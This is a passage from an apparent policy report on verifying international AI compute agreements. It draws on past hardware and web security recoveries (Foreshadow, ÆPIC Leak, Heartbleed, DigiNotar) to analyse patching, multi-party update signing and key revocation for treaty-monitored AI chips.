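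The reference service can also be wrong. For a short time after the Downfall announcement, it returned either the new data or the old, insecure data for the same type of processor, depending on whether the request used capital letters. Intel also corrected a verification library that sometimes left out the names of relevant advisories, although it still reported the machine's overall status correctly. A verifier can guard against such errors by keeping every signed record it receives and comparing records with other verifiers.

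### Foreshadow and the renewal of credentials

The Foreshadow flaw, an early test of this process, exposed data inside SGX's protected memory, including the keys that signed attestations. In *Foreshadow*, Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2018) used copied keys to produce attestations that a remote party accepted, even though the code was running outside the protected memory.

One team of researchers reported the Foreshadow flaw to Intel on 3 January 2018, and a second team independently reported it on 23 January. The CERT Coordination Center's *Intel processors are vulnerable to a speculative execution side-channel attack* (2018) gives 14 April as the date of Intel's notification. The researchers' dates seem a better guide to when Intel knew, since CERT may have recorded its own contact with the company. Intel made the flaw public in its *Q3 2018 Speculative Execution Side Channel Update*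 (2018) on 14 August, 223 days after the first report. According to eWEEK's *Intel SGX at Risk From Foreshadow Speculative Execution Attack*, Intel said it had released the microcode earlier in the year and that the matching operating system and hypervisor updates were available that day.

Stolen keys were especially damaging because SGX at the time protected users' privacy by having processors sign as anonymous members of a group. A verifier could confirm that a genuine Intel processor had signed but not which one, so one compromised machine cast doubt on all of them. The newer scheme gives each machine a separate key, which at least lets a verifier exclude a single machine once it learns of a theft.

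Stopping the leak would not have prevented attackers from using keys they had already copied, so Intel also replaced the keys. The new microcode raised the security version number and, as Intel explains, gave protected programs new attestation keys and new sealing keys, which encrypt data for storage. Anjuna, a security company, reports that Intel also invalidated the old signing group, so Intel's attestation service no longer accepted that group's signatures, including any forged with a copied key.

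Stored data needed separate treatment because an operator who went back to the old microcode could regain access to data sealed under the old keys. Anjuna recommended encrypting this data again with keys available only to patched machines. CERT also advised operators to consider new keys for their applications. These measures could not show whether anyone had used the flaw before August. Van Bulck and colleagues thought that an intrusion would probably leave no trace in ordinary logs, and that an attacker who controlled the machine could alter the logs anyway.

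This kind of renewal also depends on the chip's root key staying secret. Unmitigated Risk reports that in March 2026 a researcher extracted an SGX root key from Intel's Gemini Lake processors, and describes the problem as unpatchable because the key is stored in hardware fuses.

### A patch that Intel had to withdraw

Patches released quickly can introduce new problems. Spectre, a family of flaws that let one program infer another's data, became public on 3 January 2018, and Intel and its partners soon began distributing new microcode. By 11 January, Intel had acknowledged reports that some updated machines were restarting more often than they should. On 22 January, it told computer makers, cloud providers and users to stop installing the affected versions. A few days later, Microsoft released a Windows update that turned off the part of the protection that depended on those versions.

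Intel issued replacement microcode for some of its Skylake processors on 7 February, 16 days after the withdrawal. Replacements for the Haswell and Broadwell processors on which customers had first noticed the restarts followed at the end of the month. In April, Intel said it would not produce a fix for several older families.

The blind-period sum from the first section needs a small correction for such cases. The first available fix was unusable, so the time to make a fix started again, and part of the rollout had to be reversed. A verifier that had counted machines as recovered in mid-January would have had to stop counting them.

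A recall also conflicts with rollback protection. Operators had good reason to return to an earlier version, but a device that strictly refuses older versions would have kept them on the faulty one. An agreement shouldn't let operators lower the version number, because a prover could then invent a fault in a patch to get its old flaw back. It would be better for the maker to reissue the earlier code under a new, higher number. The verifier could then see that a machine was stable but again unprotected, and apply the interim restrictions until a sound patch arrived.

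Intel faced a similar problem in 2022, when updates caused malfunctions on some of its products. It had planned for its production attestation service to require the updates from 19 July, but postponed this, aiming to enforce them no later than 18 April 2023. The fixes were effective, and the delay affected only proof that they had been installed. For a verifier that relied on Intel's service, however, those nine months would have counted as part of the blind period.

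### Services that accepted outdated machines

The clearest evidence that proof can lag far behind repair comes from a flaw that researchers reported to Intel in December 2021. Known as ÆPIC Leak, it could expose secrets held in SGX, including signing keys. SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, the website that accompanies the study by van Schaik and colleagues, gives the dates:

| Date | Event | Days since public disclosure |
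|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2021 | Researchers report the flaw to Intel | −247 |
| 9 August 2022 | The flaw becomes public | 0 |
| 4 October 2022 | Secret Network stops registering machines | 56 |
| 29 November 2022 | TCB recovery for some processors | 112 |
| January 2023 | TCB recovery for popular SGX servers and desktops | about 145 to 175 |

Intel originally planned the TCB recovery for 7 March 2023, 210 days after disclosure, but brought it forward after the researchers showed what the delay allowed. To give suppliers time to update, Intel's service continued to rate vulnerable machines as trusted until the recovery, even though patches existed for some of them.

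Secret Network, a blockchain that uses SGX to keep transactions private, relied on those ratings. It was then worth about $150 million. Every machine that joined received the same master secret, and the researchers obtained it from a vulnerable machine that had passed the network's checks. With it they could have read all the private transactions since the current chain began. The developers froze registration three days after the researchers confirmed the problem. They reopened it in November, at first only for processor types without the flaw.

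An estimated 4% of the machines registered before the freeze might have been vulnerable. That figure excludes anyone who had prepared an attack without leaving a registration record. The developers began work on a way to change the master secret, which would protect future transactions but not past ones.

PowerDVD, a program for playing high-definition discs, accepted vulnerable machines even though Intel's service rated them as out of date. Few of its customers would have installed a BIOS update to watch a film, so a strict rule would have lost the company much of its market. The researchers extracted attestation keys from an old machine and used them to obtain the disc keys the system was supposed to protect.

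A treaty verifier wouldn't lose customers by being strict, but it could face similar pressure to accept unpatched machines. Rejecting them might mean declaring a large share of a country's computing power unverified, perhaps during a diplomatic crisis, when accepting them for one more month would look harmless. The parties could reduce this pressure by agreeing on the consequences beforehand. SGX.Fail suggests that Secret Network could freeze registration automatically whenever someone discloses a serious flaw. An agreement could admit no new machines to the trusted list until they prove they have the patch. It could also avoid giving every machine the same secret. Van Schaik and colleagues recommend using several keys to limit the damage from any one leak.

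Intel now lets verifiers get new reference data sooner. When Downfall became public in August 2023, a verifier could obtain the data the same day instead of waiting months for the recovery date. Verifiers had to request the data explicitly, and they still do.

### When the update mechanism is at fault

All of these recoveries depended on processors accepting only genuine microcode. Security researchers at Google found that many AMD server processors used a weak hash function when checking microcode signatures (CVE-2024-56161). Someone who already controlled a machine, as the prover would in a treaty setting, could use this flaw to load microcode that AMD had not written, even on a server running SEV-SNP, AMD's protected environment.

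Google reported the flaw on 25 September 2024, and AMD gave its customers a fix 83 days later, on 17 December. The two companies announced the flaw on 3 February 2025, 131 days after the report, which was a shorter private period than for Foreshadow or ÆPIC Leak. Google held back the full details for another month to give operators time to install the update.

A flaw in the microcode signature check makes it hard to prove that a patch has been installed. False microcode might return a false version number, and an ordinary software check on the main processor could not rule this out. AMD instead relied on the chip's separate security processor, which signs SEV-SNP attestations. Operators had to install a BIOS update and restart, which loaded microcode with a corrected signature check. Some models also needed new security processor firmware. Customers could then confirm the fix from the attestation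 report.

The recovery worked because the component that confirmed the repair was not the one that had failed. Before relying on any updatable device, a verifier should ask which component would confirm an update if the update check were broken. If only the broken component could do so, a patch may still stop new tampering, but inspectors would need another way to confirm the patch, such as the memory scan described earlier. A genuine signature from the maker proves only that the maker approved the code, which may not be enough when the maker and the verifier are in rival countries.

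### Heartbleed

Nearly everything about the patch for Heartbleed was favourable. Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a free software library that a large share of the world's websites used to encrypt their connections. A missing check let anyone on the internet read fragments of a server's memory, which might contain passwords or the server's private key. The fix was small, free and available on the day of disclosure, and it required no new BIOS. News outlets around the world covered the flaw.

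The faulty version of OpenSSL came out on 14 March 2012, and the flaw became public 754 days later, on 7 April 2014. A Google researcher had reported it to the OpenSSL developers about a week before the announcement, and engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently at about the same time. That week was much shorter than the embargoes on processor flaws. Most operators learned of the flaw and the fix at the same time.

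Durumeric, Li and colleagues (2014), in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, scanned the internet repeatedly to track patching. They estimated that 24% to 55% of popular sites with encrypted connections were initially vulnerable. The 100 most popular sites had all patched within 48 hours. Among the million most popular sites, about 11% of those with encryption were still vulnerable two days after disclosure. Patching levelled off after about two weeks, and about 3% were still vulnerable almost two months after disclosure.

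The researchers then wrote to the operators of the machines that were still vulnerable. Of those they contacted first, 39.5% patched, compared with 26.8% of a group they had not yet contacted. The message raised the rate by nearly half, though most recipients still did not patch. A treaty body should do better, because it would know who owned each machine and could penalize delay. But it would also face some operators who delayed on purpose, which the Heartbleed researchers had little reason to expect.

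Outsiders could measure the repair only because a vulnerable server behaved differently when they contacted it over the internet, so they did not have to trust the operator's report. Few microcode flaws can be tested remotely, which is why microcode patches need attestation. Where a remote test is possible, a verifier should probably prefer it to a version number, because the test checks for the flaw itself.

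### Why a patch does not recover a secret

Patching a server against Heartbleed stopped it from leaking data, but anyone who had already copied its private key could still impersonate it. The internet company Cloudflare at first doubted that attackers could obtain private keys this way, so it set up a test server and invited people to try. Several succeeded within a day.

Each affected operator therefore had to install the patch, generate a new private key, obtain a certificate for it, and have the issuer revoke the old certificate, in that order. The patch had to come first because a key generated before it might leak in the same way. Without revocation, the copied key could still be used with the old certificate until the certificate expired.

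Far fewer operators finished this work than installed the patch. Durumeric, Li and colleagues found that only about 10% of sites still vulnerable two days after disclosure replaced their certificates during the next month. Of those, 14% kept the same private key, so their new certificates gave no protection, and only about 9% of the vulnerable sites ended the month with a new key.

Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, found somewhat better results. Three weeks after disclosure, operators of the million most popular sites had reissued less than 27% of the certificates that the flaw could have exposed and revoked less than 13%. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Durumeric, Li and colleagues excluded operators who had patched in the first two days, who were probably more diligent. On either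 measure, most exposed keys remained in use after most servers had stopped leaking. Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues also saw revocations fall sharply at weekends, even just after the announcement, which suggests that people did much of the work by hand.

Installed patches were easy to count, but a copied key left no trace. A verifier could make the same error by declaring a system recovered when 99% of its machines run the new software. If the flaw could have exposed attestation keys, the count should include only machines that have both the patch and a new key, and only once the verifier has stopped accepting the old one. Intel's practice of tying new keys to a higher version number is useful here because it combines patching and key replacement, two tasks that website operators had to remember separately.

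Some secrets cannot be reissued. Secret Network could change its master key but could not make past transactions private again. In an AI agreement, a flaw in the verifier's equipment might expose a company's model or training data, and no later patch would make them secret again. The prover bears that risk, and so may be reluctant to reconnect repaired equipment even when the verifier is satisfied with it.

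### Finding flaws and fixing them with AI

AI tools can help find and repair flaws, but they do not speed up every step equally. In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems searched widely used software for flaws that the organisers had planted. They found 54 and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied patches for 11. AI systems have advanced considerably since then, so these proportions are only a rough guide.

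The federal warnings of December 2026 about cryptographic systems are more recent but less precise. Some flaws were apparently discovered before a usable fix existed, since the NSA made provision for systems that operators could not fix immediately. The warnings do not include counts of flaws found or fixed, so they cannot show that flaws are generally being found faster than they are fixed.

The contest also stopped at a working patch, before the board maker's tests, the restart and the proof of installation. The 52-day median for BIOS updates covers only the board maker's tests. Suppose that AI tools had cut the time to make a fix from 60 days to 10 in the earlier example of 100,000 chips. The blind period would fall from 390 days to 340. If the fix still took 60 days but an honest researcher had used similar tools to find the mistake on day 30 instead of day 210, the blind period would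 fall to 210 days. As before, earlier discovery saves more time than a quicker fix, but only if whoever finds the mistake reports it.

A prover can run the same tools and keep the results secret. Finding more flaws also means having to recover more often. In the example, the rollout ends 180 days after the report, so two such flaws a year, evenly spaced, would keep the check broken almost all the time, even if researchers reported both immediately.

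Long embargoes are harder to defend when capable AI tools for finding flaws are widely available. They depend on nobody else finding the flaw before the announcement, which was already doubtful before AI tools were much use. Two teams reported Foreshadow within 20 days of each other, and two found Heartbleed within about a week. If capable tools are widely available, a verifier should assume that the prover also knows of any flaw that one laboratory has found, and should suspend reliance on the affected component when the private report arrives, before the public advisory.

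## Who signs a patch when the parties are rivals

An ordinary computer installs an update if the maker has signed it. Customers accept this because they already trusted the maker to build the machine, and because a company caught sabotaging its own products would lose its business. Neither reason applies well to an agreement between rival states, because the maker is probably a company in one of them and may have to obey that state's government.

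The most obvious danger is a backdoor. An update that repairs one flaw can introduce another that may look like an honest mistake. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mention speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. Cryptographers had years to study those standards, but a state might have only days to check a rival's emergency patch.

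The maker could also sign false firmware to help its own government cheat. The device would accept this firmware because its signature was genuine, and the firmware could then report the fingerprint of approved software while doing something else. Baker and colleagues conclude that a verifier who cannot trust the chip's designer needs a secure way to revoke the designer's signing key.

Publishing even an honest patch may reveal the flaw it fixes, because anyone can compare the old code with the new. Commercial makers can accept this risk because most of their customers want to be safe. But a state that wants to cheat decides when to patch its own thousands of machines, and could exploit the flaw until then.

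### Devices that need several signatures

Three linked reports from 2025 propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, as a way for rivals to share control of a device. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a small auxiliary computer, the guarantee processor, which sits between an AI chip and the outside world. It would see the chip's data and instructions and sign statements about them. If the parties wanted, it could also block work that broke agreed rules. A tamper-proof enclosure would surround both processors and erase their secret keys if anyone opened it. The design would be open source so every government could inspect it.

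The full system is still a proposal. Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to compromise on security, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a description of hardware-based remote enforcement as "highly speculative" and "unproven". The update rules still matter because any device that rivals share and engineers can patch will need such rules.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how the device would check an update. The device stores the public keys of *n* authorised signers, such as five governments, and a required number of signatures, *k*. When an update arrives, the guarantee processor hashes it and checks each attached signature against the hash. It accepts the update once it has counted valid signatures from *k* different signers on its list. *Governable AI* (2025), a separate proposal, has a similar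 option for approving governance rules.

The number of signatures required can depend on the type of update. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for a new version of the whole system and a smaller majority for changing a setting within a fixed range. An update can also change the list of signers. This could let the parties admit a new state without replacing hardware, but it could also let a large enough group remove an existing signer.

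If a patch needs signatures from *k* of *n* parties and each has one vote, any *k* of them can impose a harmful update, and any *n* − *k* + 1 can block a necessary one. Raising *k* by one therefore means that it takes one more party to impose an update and one fewer to block it. With five signers and a unanimity rule, all five would have to conspire to impose a bad update, but any one could block a repair. If only three of the five must sign, it takes three to do either.

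Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto, because the others could otherwise write rules that slow the chips a state relies on, or force it to share its technology. They say that when a rule needs *k* of *n* votes, a state can protect itself by holding *n* − *k* votes, but it needs one more. If three of five votes are enough, a state with two would still lose to the other three. A veto also slows the adoption of new rules and keeps them only as strict as the most risk-tolerant party will accept.

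### Expiry and lockdown

Signatures determine which updates a device will accept, but they do not make its owner install any. Petrie and Aarne think voluntary updates are enough if the parties use the devices only for attestation, since the attestation shows which version is running. But if the devices enforce rules, an owner who dislikes the new rules can keep the old firmware.

Aarne and Petrie therefore give each version a limited life, for example three months, measured by a clock inside the device. If the owner has not installed a new version by then, the device locks. The earliest versions might last only a month, because engineers would still be finding bugs. Petrie and Aarne describe a variant in which the device regularly needs a new licence that specifies the lowest acceptable version. Operators could deliver updates and licences by any channel, so the machines would not need an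 internet connection.

Expiry limits how long a rollout can take. In the earlier example, 1,000 of the 100,000 chips still lacked the update after 90 days. With a three-month expiry, those chips would stop working unless the owner had also found a way to defeat the clock. Expiry also limits a subtler trick, in which a state delays installing stricter rules until everyone else has done so, and is then briefly the only one able to break them.

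The drawback is that a diplomatic deadlock could stop every device. Any party with a veto could threaten to let the firmware expire and demand concessions for its signature. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting some of the approvers extend the life of the current version. If one approver is enough, no other party can block the extension. But that approver could publicly sign a stricter version while secretly extending the old one and running it in some of its data centres. The devices there could not detect that a newer version existed.

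Requiring only a majority for an extension makes it harder for one approver to withhold approval and make demands, but if there are only three approvers, two could still do this together to the third. Attestation would expose machines still running the old version, except for any that the owner claimed to have lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's signing key in a device that numbers its signatures and blocks conflicting ones, but they leave the details to future research.

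Instead of locking down, expired devices could fall back on a restrictive baseline, such as allowing only small clusters or models already approved as safe. This would reduce the damage if talks failed. However, Petrie and Aarne warn that if the parties cannot revoke the baseline, they cannot patch a flaw in it without the users' cooperation.

### A state that withholds its signature

The hardest case for any of these rules is a state that benefits from the flaw. Suppose five states share a flexHEG system, and state A has secretly found a way to switch off the restrictions on its own chips. On day 0, all five install firmware that expires after 90 days. Engineers in state B discover the flaw on day 30 and have a patch ready on day 60. Four states sign it, but state A does not, saying its experts are still checking it for backdoors.

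The other four cannot easily show that this is an excuse, because an honest state that distrusted B might say the same. The table assumes that state A's method also defeats the expiry clock.

| Update rule | Can the other four issue the repair? | The other four's chips | State A's chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, no expiry | No | Stay unrepaired and keep obeying the rules | Escape the rules |
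| Quorum of 3 in 5, no expiry | Yes, on day 60 | Receive the repair; the four could also vote to lift the rules | Escape the rules, but lack the repair unless A installs it |
| Unanimity with automatic expiry | No | Lock on day 90 | Escape the rules |
| Unanimity with expiry, but any one party can extend | No | Stay unrepaired and keep obeying the rules | Escape the rules |

State A's chips escape the rules in every row. The flaw does the most harm on A's machines, and A decides what to install there, so no voting rule alone can complete the repair. The quorum still lets the other four states demand attestations from the new version, and A must then install it, forge the evidence or openly fail the check. It also lets them lift the restrictions on their own chips, so that A is no longer the only state free of those restrictions.

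Automatic expiry gives the worst result here. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state with a way round the system could increase its advantage by refusing to sign any update and letting everyone else's chips lock. But if A's method did not bypass the expiry clock, A's chips would also lock on day 90, and A would have a strong reason to sign. The other four may have to decide whether to let the firmware expire without knowing whether A can bypass the clock.

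A quorum of 3 in 5 also has weaknesses, since A could block the repair with two allies, and any three states could impose harmful rules on the rest. One compromise would be to require unanimity for new rules and a quorum for repairs. But the two are hard to tell apart, because a device can check that a new setting is within an agreed range but has no simple way to check that new code only fixes a flaw. The parties could limit the risk by making a quorum's repair expire after 90 days unless everyone ratified it. If it expired, the devices would return to the previous version under tight restrictions.

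The parties could also use remedies outside the device. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements. Six include kill switches or firmware-based licensing, which could face a similar problem depending on who controls the signatures. Seven include on-site inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten would power off hardware whenever monitoring cannot give enough assurance, and have inspectors keep checking that it stays off. They consider a complete shutdown reliable because the operator can cut power to a whole facility at a single point.

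An agreement could apply this to withheld signatures by requiring any party that has not signed a repair within, say, 30 days to power down its own affected chips until it signs. State A would then lose computing power by delaying, while an honest state with real doubts would have a strong reason to explain them quickly. A could still turn the inspectors away, but the others would know at once.

### Whether agreements that only verify fail more gently

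Aarne and Petrie think that an agreement using the devices only to verify compliance would probably be more stable than one using them to enforce rules on the chips. If one side cheats under a verification-only agreement, the other can stop complying as soon as it finds out. Under an agreement with enforced rules, the other side must first find a way to free its own chips, while the cheater's lead grows.

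They illustrate the incentives with a simple model of two rival states. Continued cooperation is worth 1 to each, winning an AI race is worth *W*, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If a race would end in catastrophe with probability *p*, and the first state to cheat would otherwise win with probability *q*, then the agreement is stable as long as

*W* × (1 − *p*) × *q* < 1

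With their example values of *W* = 1.5 and *p* = 0.1, cheating is worthwhile only if *q* is above about 0.74. They also say that cooperation is stable for any *q* if *p* > 1/*W*. This appears to be a slip, because setting *q* to 1 in the inequality gives *p* > 1 − 1/*W*, which makes the threshold in their example 33% rather than 67%. The correction does not affect their comparison of the two kinds of agreement, which depends on *q*.

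For instance, if *q* were 0.6 under a verification-only agreement, cheating would be worth 0.81, less than cooperating. If enforced rules slowed the other side's response and raised *q* to 0.8, cheating would be worth 1.08. These values are only illustrations, since nobody has measured *q*.

The argument assumes that someone detects the cheating quickly, which a verification break can prevent. In the earlier example, a firmware mistake went unnoticed for 210 days, long enough for a cheat to finish two 100-day training runs under either kind of agreement. In a verification-only agreement, the honest side could respond on day 210. If the agreement also enforced rules on the chips, and the honest side needed another 120 days to free its chips from them, the cheat would have a lead of 330 days, enough for a third run.

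Much of that difference comes from the veto. If a quorum could lift the rules in 10 days, the cheat's lead would be 220 days, nearly as short as under verification alone. An agreement that enforces rules could therefore recover most of the lost stability by letting a quorum suspend them after a proven break, although the quorum might also suspend them for bad reasons.

Another advantage of enforced rules, which the comparison of leads leaves out, is that a state can't suddenly abandon them, because it can't rewrite them alone. Under a verification-only agreement, every party keeps large numbers of unrestricted chips, and Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a collapse could start a very fast and dangerous race. In their model, a more dangerous race makes cheating less attractive and the agreement more stable, but it also makes any collapse worse. They say enforced rules would be preferable if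 cheating could give a party a decisive advantage within hours, which they did not find plausible in 2025.

Another weakness is the assumption that losing the race is as bad as a catastrophe. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, cheating would become the better choice when *q* passed 0.68 instead of 0.74. Aarne and Petrie recognise that a more realistic value would make cheating more tempting.

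Their argument is most convincing for the withheld signature. In a verification-only agreement, state A could not lock anyone else's chips or leave its rivals as the only ones obeying the rules. Each verifier could stop accepting the flawed version on its own, and A would have to install the repair or go without verification. The argument is much less reassuring about flaws that nobody has reported.

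### Checking a patch before signing it

Requiring several signatures helps only if the signers understand what they are signing. In a joint source review, engineers from each party would read the changed code and ask the programmers who wrote it to justify each choice. Aarne and Petrie think this would make it much harder to hide a backdoor, because a choice with no good technical reason would stand out. The flexHEG reports suggest open-source security hardware such as OpenTitan and Caliptra as possible starting points. Baker and colleagues also discuss formal verification, or proving mathematically that code meets its specification. It takes a lot of work and suits small programs best, which is a good reason to keep the guarantee processor's software simple.

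The device runs a compiled version of the source code, so reading the source is not enough. With reproducible builds, the same source code and tools always produce an identical file. Each party would compile the reviewed code on its own computers and sign the update only if the hash of its file matched that of the official copy. Nobody would have to trust whoever compiled the official copy. A match shows that the file came from the reviewed code, but that code could still contain a flaw that every reviewer missed. The compiler could also be compromised, and Baker and colleagues include a secure compiler among the ways to confirm that software is authentic.

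The verifier also needs the correct fingerprint for its list of approved software. If it cannot trust the fingerprint the designer provides, Baker and colleagues suggest that the prover and verifier simulate a compliant start-up together in a protected environment and record the result.

Rebuilding a chip design in the same way is much harder. Baker and colleagues note that the programs that turn a design into a physical layout may not give the same result each time, and that designing a single modern chip can use 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores.

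In a joint review, every reviewing government learns of the flaw before any machine has the repair, and one of them may be planning to exploit it. Restrictions on the affected machines should therefore start when the review does. If the review took 30 days and installation another 90, the restrictions would last 120 days. The parties should also set a deadline for objections in advance, or a state could prolong the review to avoid signing.

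### Removing the designer's authority to sign

Joint approval achieves little if the designer's signature alone is still enough to install a patch. Because secure boot requires the manufacturer's signature, Petrie and Aarne expect the parties would need the designer's help even to install shared verification code on existing chips. As part of that help, the designer could sign one last update that replaces its own key with the parties' list. Baker and colleagues describe key revocation as a common function of cryptographic systems. But if the boot ROM contains the designer's key and nothing can override it, no update can remove the designer's authority, and the parties may need new chips.

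The parties could instead require the designer's signature alongside their own. The designer knows the code best and might catch mistakes that the governments' reviewers would miss. But the requirement would give the designer, and perhaps its government, a veto over every repair.

Aarne and Petrie suggest another option for two blocs that do not trust each other. Each bloc would make its own guarantee processor to the same specification, and the device would work only when the two processors gave the same output. A backdoor in one bloc's processor would be of little use unless the other's had it too. This would add expense, and in their example security doubles from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's cost. Each bloc could sign updates for its own processor, but it could also lock the devices by issuing an update that made the outputs disagree. They also describe a version with three processors and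 majority voting, which would keep working if only one processor disagreed.

In the network-tap design by Cankaya and colleagues, each side relies only on its own computers, so it could in principle patch them without the other's signature. To support this approach, they cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance about a shared chip against a highly capable adversary. Engineers also cannot patch the kinds of hardware tampering that the survey covers once the chips are in use. The taps would expose prohibited work only after it had happened, so they suit a verification-only agreement better.

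## Revoking certificates and device keys

Heartbleed showed that copied keys still work after a patch until someone revokes them. An issuer can revoke a key without touching the device or asking its owner, which makes revocation attractive to a verifier that expects obstruction.

The web has the longest record of large-scale revocation. A website proves its identity with a certificate signed by a certificate authority, an issuer that browsers trust. Schanck (2025), in *Clubcards for the WebPKI*, counted over 900 million valid certificates and over 8 million revoked ones in November 2024. Attestation keys follow the same pattern, with the chip's maker as the issuer, the chip as the website and the verifier as the browser.

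### How the notice travels

The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of issuers and browser makers, sets the rules for web certificates. Its *Latest Baseline Requirements* let only the certificate's owner, the issuer or the office that checked the owner's identity start a revocation. A researcher or browser maker who suspects a problem can report it to the issuer, which has 24 hours to investigate and reply with preliminary findings. Once the issuer has recorded a certificate as revoked, it has another 24 hours to publish the revocation.

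The oldest way to publish a revocation is a revocation list, a signed file of the certificates that an issuer has withdrawn. Browsers download the file and check it for each certificate they receive. Lists go out of date between updates, which issuers typically make at fixed intervals of a day to a month, according to *Shaping a Quantum-Resistant Future* (2026). The web's rules require a new list at least every four or seven days, depending on the type of certificate. The lists are also large. The blogger zhullyb (2025) cites a Mozilla estimate that the 3,000 lists in use total about 300 megabytes.

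An online status check avoids downloading a revocation list. The browser sends the certificate's serial number to the issuer's server, which returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown". This status can be more recent than the list, but the browser has to wait for it, and the request reveals to the issuer which site the person is visiting.

Browser makers have therefore begun to collect the issuers' lists themselves, compress them and push the result to every copy of the browser. Chrome turned off both older checks by default in 2012 and moved to its own selective list. Firefox now uses a system called CRLite, which Mozilla says can store every revocation on the user's computer with about 300 kilobytes of updates a day. *Atlas* (2026) applies the same idea to small connected devices, for which full lists and online checks are impractical. Each manufacturer would publish a compressed list of its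 revoked devices, and the gateways that devices connect through would check a local copy.

### When no answer arrives

If a browser cannot find out whether a certificate has been revoked, it can either reject the certificate ("hard fail" in Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox*) or accept it ("soft fail"). According to *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025), most browsers accept the certificate when the issuer's server does not respond, and revocation is rarely effective. This is a serious weakness because someone who can intercept a connection and impersonate a website can usually block the status check too. Browser makers tolerate it because hard fail would cut people off from thousands of legitimate sites whenever an issuer's server broke down.

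The Baseline Requirements advise anyone who relies on a certificate to check whether it has been revoked, but do not require it. Researchers who tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system in 2015 found that no mobile browser checked at all, and that Chrome's list contained 0.35% of all revocations. A more recent summary on daily.dev puts Chrome's coverage at 1% and Firefox's at 100%. However, Firefox appears to have had a gap in its coverage. A user reported in Mozilla's *Bug 1429800* that it accepted revoked certificates from Let's Encrypt, a large free issuer, after that issuer stopped offering online checks and before the new revocation lists took effect.

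A treaty verifier could avoid most of this. It has one set of checking software to update, while the web has billions of browsers. A list of every key in a fleet of 100,000 chips would take up a few megabytes, so the verifier could store the whole list and reject any chip whose status it could not confirm. It should keep the list on its own computers, because otherwise an accidental or deliberate outage at the maker's server would force it to choose between rejecting the whole fleet and accepting keys without checking them.

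### Certificates that expire on their own

Every certificate has an end date, which a browser can check without asking anyone. A short lifetime therefore limits how long a stolen key is useful, even if nobody notices the theft. The CA/Browser Forum has adopted this schedule for websites:

| Date of issue | Longest permitted lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
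| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

*Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC-081v3* (Zacharopoulos, 2025) reports that 25 of the 30 issuers that voted supported the change. The limits apply only to new certificates, so a 398-day certificate issued on 14 March 2026 will remain valid until mid-April 2027. The rules let issuers choose whether to revoke certificates that last a week or less. Someone who steals the key to such a certificate is certain to get a few days of use, whereas under ordinary revocation a stolen key might stop working within a day in browsers that check for revocation and keep working for months in those that don't.

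Renewal must include a new check, or it merely extends any earlier mistake. The ballot in *Voting Period Begins* (Wilson, 2025) therefore also cuts how long an issuer can reuse its earlier proof that a customer controls a domain name, eventually from 398 days to 10. Renewal should also include a new key, a step some website operators overlooked after Heartbleed.

Short lifetimes also help keep ordinary revocation lists shorter, because expired certificates can be removed from them. Schanck (2025), in *CRLite*, expects short lifetimes to reduce the amount of data that Firefox has to send. The main drawback is dependence on the renewal service. If a maker in one country renewed the attestation certificates of chips in another every week, the maker's government could order it to stop, and within days those chips would be unable to prove anything.

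### DigiNotar

The failure of the Dutch issuer DigiNotar in 2011 showed how little revocation can do when the issuer itself has lost control. An intruder got into its systems and signed false certificates for well-known websites, including Google's. Prins (2011), in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, an interim report by the security company Fox-IT, gives most of these dates:

| Date in 2011 | Event | Days since first trace |
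|---|---|---|
| 17 June | First trace of the intruder | 0 |
| 10 July | Intruder creates a false Google certificate | 23 |
| 19 July | DigiNotar finds 128 false certificates and revokes them | 32 |
| 4 August | Use of the false Google certificate rises sharply | 48 |
| 29 August | The false certificate becomes public and DigiNotar revokes it | 73 |
| 1 September | DigiNotar's server starts rejecting certificates it has no record of | 76 |
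| About 4 September | Browser makers move to reject everything from DigiNotar | about 79 |

DigiNotar knew of the intrusion for 41 days before the public did. *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, criticises the company for not promptly telling its customers or the government. By the end of July, DigiNotar had revoked more than 300 false certificates, but it missed the one for Google because that certificate did not appear in its records.

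In August, browsers at about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, checked the status of that certificate with DigiNotar's server. The browsers worked as intended, but the server returned "good" for any serial number it had not recorded as revoked, including numbers it had no record of at all. A user in Iran raised the alarm after Chrome warned him of a problem with the certificate.

Fox-IT counted 531 false certificates. According to Threatpost's *Final Report on DigiNotar Hack Shows Total Compromise of CA Servers*, the intruder had controlled all eight of the company's issuing servers and might have made other certificates that nobody has identified. An issuer cannot revoke a certificate it does not know about, so browser makers had to reject everything DigiNotar had signed, including genuine certificates. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government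 in the Netherlands* describes the effect on Dutch public services, which had relied on the company. DigiNotar went bankrupt the same month.

The rule it belatedly adopted on 1 September is a good one for a verifier to use from the start. A list of bad keys protects only against leaks that someone has found. If the parties register every genuine key when they install a chip, the verifier can reject all others. A forger who gains access to the maker's signing system then cannot pass off invented chips as genuine, but could still copy the keys of registered ones.

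### Deadlines, and a court order against one

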